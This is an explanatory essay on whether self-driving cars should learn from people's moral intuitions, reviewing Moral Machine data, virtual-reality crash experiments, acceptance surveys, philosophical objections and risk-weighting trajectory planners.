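# Human moral intuitions as training input for self-driving cars, and whether their biases should be filtered out

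## What does it mean to teach a self-driving car from moral intuitions?

The software that steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car sometimes moves danger from one person to another. Some researchers have proposed that it should learn from ordinary people's moral judgements how to distribute that danger. A common refinement is that it should learn what people find right, but not their panic, prejudices or carelessness.

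A self-driving car with one passenger comes upon a pedestrian on a crosswalk, too late to stop. If it keeps going, the pedestrian dies. If it swerves, it hits a roadblock and the passenger dies. This is a traffic dilemma, a described or simulated situation in which every option open to the vehicle harms someone. Such cases are rare, but Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash sometimes, that some of their decisions just before a crash will have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to write human morals into software.

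In everyday driving, a car often has to overtake a cyclist on a two-way road. Giving the cyclist more room leaves less room between the car and oncoming traffic. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an extra half metre lowers the chance of striking the cyclist from 5 in a million to 2 in a million, but raises the chance of a head-on collision from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. Total collisions go down, but a head-on collision may hurt more people, while the cyclist is unprotected and has put nobody else in danger. Let *w* be the weight given to a head-on collision, where striking the cyclist has a weight of 1. Moving over removes 3 units of harm and adds 2*w*, so it is better only if *w* is below 1.5.

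Sensors can't measure *w*, which depends partly on injury statistics and partly on a moral weight, and it gets into the software whether or not anyone thinks of it as ethics. An essay from Brookings, a Washington research institute, makes roughly this point when it urges people to look past trolley cases and question the engineers who choose a system's objectives. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts named fairness, the protection of vulnerable road users, obedience to traffic rules and passenger comfort among their reasons. Those reasons can conflict when a car passes a cyclist. Most surveys, however, have focused on deadly cases. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) regard this as a gap, since ordinary driving is mostly low-stakes and a poor low-stakes decision can lead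 to a high-stakes one.

### From an answer to a manoeuvre

Under this proposal, people judge cases and researchers fit a model to their answers. The model, or a rule someone draws from it, then guides the vehicle.

The best-known source of answers is the Moral Machine, an online game that showed visitors pairs of unavoidable crashes and asked which outcome they preferred. The crashes differed in factors such as the number of people, their age, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were in the car or on the road. The game had collected nearly 40 million choices by the time the results were published in 2018.

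For the fitting, one option is a value-of-life model, a statistical model that gives each kind of potential victim a weight and predicts choices from the difference in weights. In the usual version (logistic regression) the probability that a respondent spares A rather than B is

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)),

where v_A and v_B are the two weights. Equal weights give a probability of one half. If a child had a weight of 2.0 and an adult 1.2, the model would predict that about 69% of answers spare the child. The researchers never ask anyone for these numbers. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

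The last step, getting from the fitted weights to the car's software, is the least well defined. Engineers could use the weights directly as *w* in the calculation that compares the car's possible paths. Or they could derive a rule from the weights, such as "people before animals", and write only that rule into the software. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes one attempt to turn people's judgments into a machine's decisions. Shortly after the Moral Machine results appeared, three of the same researchers and some colleagues proposed a voting-based system that would settle a dilemma by aggregating people's opinions. LaCroix objects that survey data then stand in for moral facts. This is correct as a description of the fitting, which rewards only agreement with the respondents, so if their answers contain a fault, the weights will too.

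### Intuition and considered judgement

A moral intuition is a judgement that an act is right or wrong which comes to mind without conscious inference. For example, someone sees the picture of the crosswalk and it just seems wrong to hit the pedestrian. A considered judgement is one that a person makes calmly, with the relevant facts, and without a personal stake in the answer. The two can coincide, since an intuition may survive calm reflection. A slow judgement is not always a considered one, because a passenger who thinks long and carefully about why passengers should come first still has a personal stake in the answer.

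Much of the research on faulty judgement relies on dual-process theory, the view that moral judgement comes from a fast, automatic process and a slow, effortful one. The standard illustration is a pair of stories about a runaway trolley. In one, a bystander can pull a lever that kills one person and saves five. In the other, he can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but people are more willing to sacrifice the one when the harm is impersonal, as with the lever, than when it is personal, as on the footbridge. According to the theory, the thought of pushing someone sets off an emotional reaction that the thought of pulling a lever does not.

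Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) summarise the theory for traffic in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. Emotions and readily available rules drive the fast process, which tends towards deontological answers. These follow a duty, such as "do not sacrifice an innocent person", regardless of the total harm. The slow process takes more mental resources and tends towards utilitarian answers, which minimise the total harm. A person short of time falls back on the fast process.

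The theory is a claim about where judgements come from, so it doesn't show that fast answers are faulty. One needs a separate argument to show that the slow process gets nearer to what a car ought to do. Self-driving cars do remove the need for haste, because programmers have months to make a decision that a driver had to make in under a second. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that human drivers' bad reactions in accidents were mostly fast and emotional, whereas programmers can settle a car's response in advance.

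### Three things that go by the name of bias

Complaints about "biased" training answers run together problems that need different treatment.

Random error is scatter that favours no option, as when a respondent means to spare the pedestrian but presses the wrong button. Suppose 80% of people would spare the larger group, but one answer in ten is random. The recorded share is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. Such error shrinks the fitted weights slightly without changing their order, and it does little damage when there are thousands of respondents. Careless answers do more damage when they favour one option. Cecchini and colleagues, in a survey of professional ethicists, dropped 96 of 796 recruits (12.1%) because their answers hardly varied between questions. If people who click through a survey like this tend to favour the same end of the scale, their answers push the average towards that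 end.

A systematic distortion is a consistent shift in answers caused by something irrelevant to what the car should do. In the first experiment by Frank and colleagues, 32.4% of those who imagined themselves as the passenger chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. What the car should do can hardly depend on which role a survey asked someone to imagine. A larger sample would not remove the distortion, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the shifted number.

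Contested preferences are stable preferences that some people or laws reject as discrimination. A common example is saving the young before the old. Moral Machine respondents around the world tended to favour this, while ethical guidelines for such situations often forbid valuing one life above another. Someone who would spare the child may well give the same answer tomorrow, when rested and fully informed. Better surveys will not settle the disagreement, because those who object think the preference is wrong or that a machine should not act on it.

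The boundary between a moral judgment and a distortion is not always clear. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), a study of how to match donors with patients, notes that people often show racial and gender biases "that they themselves reject as improper". If a respondent rejects such a bias once she notices it, it seems fair to call it a distortion. But another respondent may give the same answer and stand by it, and the recorded data would be identical.

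### Two demands

In these terms, the proposal is that the car's conduct should be free of the faults in human judgement and should also agree with what most people find right.

Several researchers have come close to teaching a self-driving car from moral intuitions. In *Response* (2018), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues of the Osnabrück group fitted value-of-life models to people's choices in virtual reality, but they say they do not want to "unreflectively copy human behavior for cars". Frank and colleagues warn that moral guidelines based on people's decisions may also absorb human predispositions. The kidney study recommends giving a system only the features that most people consider morally relevant, so that it cannot learn to use race, for instance, and mentions self-driving cars as another field for the same method. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take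 over control?* (2019) describes a more radical design, in which the software generates its own data for learning moral rules to reduce the risk of absorbing human prejudice. Cecchini and colleagues describe a "hybrid" approach that combines lay intuitions with the judgement of ethicists, policymakers, engineers and drivers.

The popular list of faults (too little time to react, social background, mental laziness) seems to have no single source in this literature. Different papers discuss different faults.

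The demands can conflict when most people share a prejudice, because a car without it will act in ways most people dislike. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* grants that lay intuitions are often untrained and uninformed, but calls it a grave mistake to discard them, because people who are unhappy with an algorithm's principles will decline to use it, and then nobody will benefit. Earlier research cited by Frank and colleagues found such a conflict. People approve in general of cars that minimise deaths, but would themselves prefer a car that protects them and their families. A considered judgement leaves out the personal stake that a buyer takes into account.

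Whether a car can agree with people while correcting for faults in their moral judgements depends largely on what "agree" means. If the car must match the answers people actually give, every correction reduces agreement. If it must match the answers they would give when calm, informed and disinterested, the conflict mostly disappears in theory. But nobody has a record of those answers, and people who read about a crash will react with the judgements they actually hold.

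### What cars on the road learn from

None of this describes how today's cars learned to drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, once relied heavily on recordings of good human driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds that material, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It trains its software in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. A separate program, the Critic, flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo then generates better alternatives to train on. Waymo (2026) says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. Waymo also uses written rules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a Critic tuned to safety, traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking, and an onboard layer that checks every planned path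 against physical limits and traffic laws. Feedback from riders and local communities also helps identify what needs work. This feedback is a form of human opinion, but a complaint about a jerky stop is very different from a judgement about who should bear a risk.

Tesla stays closer to imitation. Tesla's *Article 39*, its case for European approval of the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), says the core network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Release notes from August 2026, preserved in a third-party copy, Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), also mention a reinforcement-learning stage. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), gave a reason for preferring examples to rules: "codifying human values is really difficult". His example resembles the cyclist case. A car can drive through a puddle or briefly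 enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) called this a "tiny trolley problem" whose answer depends on the whole scene, including how far ahead the car can see. He has also claimed, in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with those of humans.

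Neither company mentions moral survey data in these documents, but they could still use it privately, and other developers may work differently. Frank and colleagues appear to have overstated its use when they wrote in 2019 that Moral Machine data had trained algorithms such as those in autonomous vehicles. The system LaCroix describes was a proposal.

Elluswamy's claim about values also overlooks that drivers' behavior doesn't always reflect their values. Recordings show what drivers do, including things they would condemn if someone asked them, but nobody asks. In 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said during a demonstration drive reported by InsideEVs that the car has no line of code for giving cyclists clearance; the system learns from video of people driving. The weight *w* then comes from the gaps that drivers leave. One driver squeezes past a cyclist because he misjudged the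 distance (random error), another because he is late (systematic distortion), and a third because he thinks bicycles don't belong on the road (contested preference). The camera records the gap each driver leaves but not the reason for it.

Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a Waymo research method that first copies expert driving and then infers preferences from the same recordings, so these preferences also come from how people drive. It is unclear whether deployed cars use this method.

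Developers can choose which driving to copy. Staff at Tesla graded video clips and kept those that resembled the work of a "five-star Uber driver", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023). This removes plenty of bad driving, but it makes the graders' standards matter as much as the drivers' habits. Drawing on interviews with 17 current and former employees, Business Insider alleged that Tesla had told some labellers to disregard certain road signs so that the system would drive more like a human, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. The five-star standard is also biased, because passengers award the stars and notice hard braking more readily than the distance to a cyclist.

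## Why consult ordinary people's intuitions at all?

The engineers who tune a driving program and the staff who grade video clips already bring moral standards to the job. Surveying thousands of other people needs a reason, since engineers don't poll the public on how to design a brake. Researchers have given three: people will refuse cars whose behaviour offends them (acceptance), judgements that most people share may reveal which factors matter morally (evidence), and those whom a car puts at risk should have a say in how it distributes that risk (legitimacy). These arguments would justify different things and call for different kinds of judgement.

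### Acceptance

The best-known data on acceptance come from six online surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran between June and November 2015 and published in *Science* the next year as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They paid US residents 25 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scenario, typically about 10% of the sample.

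In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral way to program the car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey (451 people), the number of pedestrians ranged from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

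The third survey (259 people) asked respondents to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised deaths. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy. According to PBS's *People want self driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians*, Bonnefon compared this attitude to how people see taxes, which are great if everyone pays them and not bad if everyone but oneself does.

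The usual remedy for such a dilemma is a law that binds everybody. In the fifth survey (376 people), average support for one stayed below the midpoint, even when the car would save ten lives. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying safer cars. As an invented example, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 95. A law requiring cars that minimise deaths would save 5 lives a year, so if it delayed the switch from human drivers by one year, it would take 180 years to make up for the 900 extra deaths.

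The direction of the result seems more credible than its size, because the same direction appeared in several formats. In 2015 respondents were stating intentions about a product they could not buy, shortly after reading scenarios in which it killed them. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new issue and may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. People who hail a driverless taxi don't buy the car, and may never ask how it allocates harm.

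A bigger problem is that the surveys do not support training cars on moral judgements. People were put off buying cars that behaved in the way they judged right, so a car trained on those judgements would be the model that sold worst. A maker who cared only about acceptance would instead train it on buyers' preferences and protect the passenger. Relying on acceptance also favours customers, who can choose another car, over pedestrians, who can't opt out of sharing the road with it.

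The argument does justify finding out what people will tolerate and treating that as a limit on the programming. This requires their raw judgements, prejudices included, because a customer's refusal to buy has the same effect whether or not she thought it through. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call themselves agnostic on whether to educate the public or accommodate it, but say policymakers need to know what people find acceptable in either case. That seems right, but it is a modest claim, since policymakers could study people's reactions in order to change them.

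### Evidence

The argument from evidence treats moral judgements somewhat like scientific observations. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses an attempt to build a machine based on this idea. Kim and his colleagues object that thoughtful experts often disagree, and that ethicists' intuitions do not differ much from other people's.

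Wide agreement can make up for individual unreliability if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. Suppose a dilemma has a right answer and each of 1,000 people independently has a 55% chance of finding it. The majority will then be right about 99.9% of the time. If some shared influence lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Agreement is therefore weak evidence until someone has ruled out a common distortion, so this argument depends on considered judgements.

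Even then it can fail. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on crash dilemmas, mentions a study in which about 90% of people would allow a bystander to divert the trolley, but only about 10% would allow pushing the man off the footbridge. Few moral judgements are so widely shared. Yet no explanation of the difference has convinced many philosophers, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander's case in 1985 and judged the diversion permissible, had changed her mind by 2008. Either she was right to do so and the 90% are wrong, or long reflection led an expert away from the truth.

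Shared judgements may still help identify factors that deserve a second look. In Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, participants in a virtual car had to choose which of two lanes to drive down. They generally spared the larger number of people, and the other variables had limited influence. Sütfeld and colleagues add that data can reveal what moral theories underrate, such as the value of animals, and where a theory clashes with a society's intuitions. Such a clash is a reason to re-examine the theory, though not necessarily to reject it.

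### Legitimacy

Many people who never ride in a self-driving car will share the road with one. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair insist that questions of justice and risk in traffic belong in a "broad public debate". Philosophers would help by formulating principles, spelling out their implications and criticising them. Paulo and Kirchmair's chapter with Leonie Möck, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, acknowledges the Moral Machine's methodological limits but concludes that public moral preferences deserve consideration.

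Bonnefon and colleagues compare self-driving software to bull bars, the metal frames some drivers mount on the front of a car. Many regulators banned bull bars because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Software could shift harm in the same way without anyone seeing it. Suppose one car model's crashes kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and another's kill seven. A slight preference for certain manoeuvres, repeated over millions of miles, would be enough to produce this difference, even without a rule about whom to hit. Whether to allow the second model on the road looks like a public decision. Even if its makers had good moral reasons for the programming, pedestrians could object that nobody consulted them.

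The argument justifies a procedure, such as a consultation or a parliamentary vote, and a survey is at best one input to that procedure. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part and did not represent anyone else. In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that trolley cases are too individualistic because they ask each person to reflect on a life-and-death dilemma. The Moral Machine's forty million answers were also given individually, so they do not amount to a collective decision.

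Legitimacy calls for informed judgements from people with a stake in the outcome, and for laws that limit what a majority may do to the rest. Raw reactions fall short because people who decide on a policy ought to know the facts. Considered judgements exclude any personal stake, which here is the reason for asking. A cyclist, for example, deserves a hearing on passing distances because the car might hit her. This argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants to write the public's moral judgements into law. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people judged it right to sacrifice the passenger but did not want the law to require it, and if the public is to have a say, that preference counts too.

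### Keeling against the Osnabrück group

The sharpest dispute over such data began with a virtual-reality experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues, in which people had seconds to decide whom to hit. The philosopher Geoff Keeling responded with a commentary, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). He named the question of how makers should program vehicles to allocate harm in collisions the "moral design problem". Sütfeld and colleagues replied in 2018.

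Keeling begins with what Sütfeld and colleagues said about context. They had cited evidence that moral intuitions vary with the situation, and had written that our ethical intuitions contain no ground truth that holds in every context. Keeling takes this as a commitment to particularism, the view that no set of general principles determines what is right in all cases, and says they need to explain how psychological data could support it. Sütfeld and colleagues answer that they meant only that if intuitions vary with context, researchers who want to know people's intuitions about crashes should test them in a situation like a crash. This reply succeeds, because a claim about how to measure intuitions doesn't require a theory of ethics.

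His next objection is harder to answer. On his reading, the group either believes that snap judgements determine what is right in a collision, which it would have to defend, or has inferred what cars ought to do from what people do. The simplest form of that inference is "most drivers in the simulator spared the larger group, so the car ought to spare the larger group". This is invalid because the conclusion contains an "ought" and the premise does not. Adding the premise that a car ought to do what most drivers in the simulator do would make the argument valid, but someone would then have to defend that premise. Kim and colleagues reject a general version of it, that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values, because people regularly cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery.

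Sütfeld and colleagues don't fully answer this objection. They say the weights in their model are easy to interpret, so engineers can change them or delete a factor to comply with the law or a moral theory. But whoever deletes a factor needs a moral reason, and the data can't provide one. Kim and colleagues make the same point about the Moral Machine, whose designers made an ethical choice when they left race out of the scenarios.

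Still, Keeling's two readings leave out a third, that a judgement can be fallible evidence of what is right without determining or entailing it. His claim that what is the case does not even "suggest" what ought to be goes further than the logical point allows. The is-ought objection still means that an argument from people's judgements to what is right needs a supporting premise. Appeals to acceptance, evidence and legitimacy are three attempts to provide one.

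Keeling questions the quality of data gathered under time pressure. Programmers, unlike drivers, have time to think, so he sees no clear reason why a driver's snap judgement should guide them. Sütfeld and colleagues reply that results were qualitatively similar under their two time limits and that answers under the longer limit, four seconds, were surprisingly consistent. They take this consistency as a sign that critical thinking had not broken down.

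This defence is weak. Consistent answers show that random error was small, but a systematic distortion would also produce consistent answers. Four seconds is also far less than the months a programmer has, and the group admits that the effect of longer times is still unknown. Keeling is right about snap judgements. But his argument does not apply to judgements that people make calmly and with the facts in front of them, so it is a reason to collect better data rather than to stop collecting it.

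He recommends using "one of our best moral theories" instead, and names utilitarianism and contractualism, which judges an act by principles that people could reasonably agree on. The Osnabrück group's reply is strongest here. The theories conflict with one another. Utilitarianism, as the group reads it, would require a car to sacrifice innocent bystanders whenever that lowers the total harm, and to hit the best-protected person, so a cyclist might suffer for wearing a helmet. A utilitarian can answer the helmet case, since a policy that penalises helmets would discourage people from wearing them and do more harm in the end. But the group also objects that the theory requires a car to minimise harm without specifying how much worse a broken spine is than a broken leg.

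Keeling's analogy is that if cars are going to learn, it makes sense to start them off with a well-developed theory such as expected utility theory, which tells an agent to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest sum. But that theory only explains how to combine the values, so somebody still has to supply them. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that a theory or a law could establish, for instance, that people come before animals, while survey data could provide a first estimate of how much extra risk to a person is acceptable to save a dog. Any such estimate depends partly on facts, which crash statistics supply better than opinion, and partly on a moral weight, which no established theory provides.

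### Principles that owe nothing to opinion

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) want to base ethics on principles that ethical theory justifies independently. They would not replace the public with a panel of experts either, because research has found professional ethicists about as vulnerable to irrelevant influences as anyone else. They use three principles. Generalisation requires that an agent's reasons would still hold if everyone who had those reasons acted on them. Utility requires the agent to choose an action that the other principles permit and that it can rationally believe will do the most good overall among those permitted. Autonomy forbids plans that an agent must regard as incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.

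Each principle yields a factual statement that observation can test. Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance wants it to use its siren on every trip to arrive sooner. If every ambulance did this, drivers might learn to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. A survey of drivers could show whether they would. People's opinions serve here as evidence of how they behave and do not decide what is right. Another example is a car that pulls into a main road without waiting for a gap. This can be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make room, but it is dangerous elsewhere.

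They also consider a dilemma in which a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but the driver behind might escape unhurt, so braking is compatible with that driver's plans, while not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's. The car should therefore brake, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require deciding whose life matters more.

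The verdict is plausible, but it rests on what is possible rather than what is likely. Kim and colleagues say outright that the driver behind needs only some possibility of escape, however improbable. If braking nearly always killed that driver, the test would still favour braking. Everyday driving mostly involves small risks, and there the test rarely settles what to do. When a car overtakes a cyclist, everyone could come through unhurt whether it passes close or moves over, so autonomy permits both. The choice then depends on utility, and calculating that requires the weight *w* of a head-on collision relative to striking the cyclist. The principles can rule out some plans completely, such as the abuse of sirens, but they can't be used to derive *w*.

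### Planners that distribute risk

Engineers have taken a more numerical route. The most discussed example is by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. At each time step the software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path would create for every road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected injury on a scale from 0 to 1. The injury estimate comes from American crash records and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, as well as on whether the person has a vehicle around them. It ignores age and gender. Paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk drop out unless nothing better is available. Among the remaining paths, the software picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort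 and progress. The risk part is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

J_B is the average risk to all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, so it penalises inequality. J_M depends on the worst injury anyone might suffer, however improbable. J_R discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The *w*'s are weights.

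In the overtaking example, the car's choice depends on the weights. Suppose that only the cyclist and one oncoming driver are at risk, and that a head-on collision counts 1.6 times as much as hitting the cyclist. With the invented probabilities from the first section, passing close gives the cyclist 5 units of risk and the driver 1.6, while moving over gives them 2 and 4.8. Passing close has a lower average risk (3.3 against 3.4) but a larger difference between the two people's risks (3.4 against 2.8). A planner that uses only J_B and J_E passes close if w_E is less than a sixth of w_B, and otherwise moves over.

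Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" version that considers only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish one and lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The results from simulated crashes were less clear. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes. The tests left out J_R because the other vehicles did not react to the car.

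Later planners have kept the general approach. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) puts weighted versions of J_B, J_E and J_M into a system that learns by trial and error. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, since a truck and a small car suffer differently in a collision and a driver may not have noticed the car in his blind spot. Their planner estimates the risk from each road user's perspective and minimises the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, compared with a planner that considered only its own vehicle, it raised that vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. They also report a criticism that the 2022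 planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. The overtaking example shows such a conflict between average risk and equality.

### Can anyone set the weights without asking?

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example, without claiming they were right. They say that a social consensus should determine the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, with user studies as the next step. They also support J_B by saying that most road users prefer it, citing the experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues. But sparing the larger group in a simulator is not the same as wanting cars to minimise average risk.

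Equal weights are not neutral. J_M measures injury and ignores probability, so it might be 0.5 where a typical risk is 0.000005, and with equal weights it would outweigh every other term. The planner therefore raises the injury to a power, γ. With γ at 20, the 0.5 shrinks to about one millionth and matters less than the risk does. The choice of γ thus determines how much the worst-off person counts, even when the weights are equal. Tolksdorf and colleagues use an average that has a similar problem. It gives the car's risk and everyone else's the same weight, and they compare overall traffic risk by that same average, which favours their planner from the start. They find the result attractive partly because human drivers also accept some risk for the benefit of others, which is again an appeal to what people do.

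The weights can be set without consulting the public. A convinced utilitarian could set w_E and w_M to zero. A regulator could take the level of safety that human drivers achieve as a first guide to acceptable risk, or rely on speed limits, which already balance safety against the flow of traffic. It is much harder to set the weights without relying on somebody's moral judgement, whether the utilitarian's, the legislature's or the engineer's. The 2025 planner's designers chose "an equal treatment of all road users", which is reasonable, but they made that choice on everyone else's behalf.

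Researchers who consult the public can ask whether the car should pass close to the cyclist or move over, but they can hardly ask what w_E should be. In the example above, answering "pass close" implies that w_E is less than a sixth of w_B, whether the respondent thought for a week or for two seconds.

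## Does having only seconds to answer change the moral judgement?

Whether people would make the same choice in two seconds as in a week depends partly on their moral judgement and partly on their reflexes. A driver who meets two people in the road has to see who they are, decide which of them to avoid, and turn the wheel. Lack of time can spoil any of these steps, and if the car hits the child, the record will be the same whichever step went wrong.

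A self-driving car also needs time to see and steer. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 14 metres a second, and its tyres limit how sharply it can turn. Its cameras may detect a figure before the software can tell whether it is a child or an adult. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, doubt that cars could always recognise such features in time. But the car doesn't need a driver's time to decide, because programmers choose the rule in advance and the computer applies it within milliseconds. An experiment on how haste affects moral judgement should therefore shorten only the time for deciding, but most experiments shorten the time for every step at once.

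Steering habits, for example, can look like moral choices. In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025) had 31 American students drive a simulated car at a constant 35 miles an hour with the brake disabled. A bus and a truck were in the left lane, one behind the other. The rear vehicle pulled out into the student's path when the student was two seconds away. Wang and colleagues called a response utilitarian if it spared the bus, which could hold more people. When the truck pulled out, 80% of responses were utilitarian, but only 40% were when the bus did. The students swerved right about twice as often as left, perhaps out of habit from driving on the right, and this probably explains part of the gap.

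The experiment also varied how long the two vehicles had been in view. The utilitarian share was 44% at four seconds, 74% at five and 61% at seven. The rear vehicle always pulled out two seconds before impact, so the longer times gave students longer to look at the road but no more time to decide. All the students faced the scenarios in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences.

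### One second or four

The most direct evidence on very short time limits comes from the virtual-reality experiment that Keeling criticised. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) recruited 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, to drive down a virtual suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and the driver chose a lane with the arrow keys. The car had no brake. There were 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. In the slow trials, drivers had four seconds before the controls locked, about 15 metres from impact. In the fast trials, they had one second. Each person completed nine trials at each speed.

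Trials with an empty lane served as a check for errors, since someone who hits the only obstacle on the road has almost certainly pressed the wrong key. Participants hit the obstacle in 2.8% of the slow trials with an empty lane and 12.0% of the fast ones.

A value-of-life model with one weight for each obstacle correctly predicted 91.6% of the slow choices but only 80.8% of the fast ones. The weights fitted to fast choices covered half the range of those fitted to slow choices. A simpler model, with one weight for each category (such as animals or humans), did about as well, and its best version correctly predicted 91.2% of slow choices and 82.3% of fast ones. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that people are ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly, and that an algorithm's decision can be preferable when time is very short.

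Wrong key presses could account for nearly all of this drop. Suppose people pressed the wrong key as often in the other trials as they did when a lane was empty. A model that matches 91.2% of the slow choices would then match about 93.6% of the choices people meant to make. If 12% of those choices were reversed by mistake, the model would match about 83.2% of the resulting key presses, close to the observed 82.3%. The real share of mistakes was probably higher, because an empty lane is easier to recognise than the difference between an old man and a younger one.

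The accuracy figures make the model look a little better than it is, because the researchers left out three people whose choices contradicted it in more than half of their trials. Those people may have been confused or may have had unusual values.

Participants showed no sign of reflexive panic in the fast trials. A frightened driver might freeze or swerve out of their lane, but including a term for the starting lane, which would have detected either tendency, did not improve the model's predictions. In the slow trials, participants showed a small omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or lesser harm caused by action. The bias was far too weak to outweigh the difference between a person and an animal, but it influenced choices between similar obstacles, and accounting for it raised the model's accuracy from 86.4% to 91.2%.

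People were more reluctant to change lanes when they had more time. If staying in lane counts as obeying a duty not to cause harm, this is the opposite of what dual-process theory predicts. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the theory may not apply to decisions made in one second.

### Is four seconds enough?

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether four seconds is too short, and whether virtual reality gives different answers from a written survey. An earlier experiment on the footbridge case gave reason to suspect that virtual reality might. Up to 70% of people pushed the man in virtual reality, while only about 10% of those who read a description approved of pushing him.

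In the first of their two studies, 43 people wore a headset and had about four seconds to answer, while 42 used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone answered 20 questions with a rendered street scene and 20 with text instead. The two groups' answers did not differ conclusively. Across both studies, people saved children in about 90% of cases, women in 60% and the elderly in 10%.

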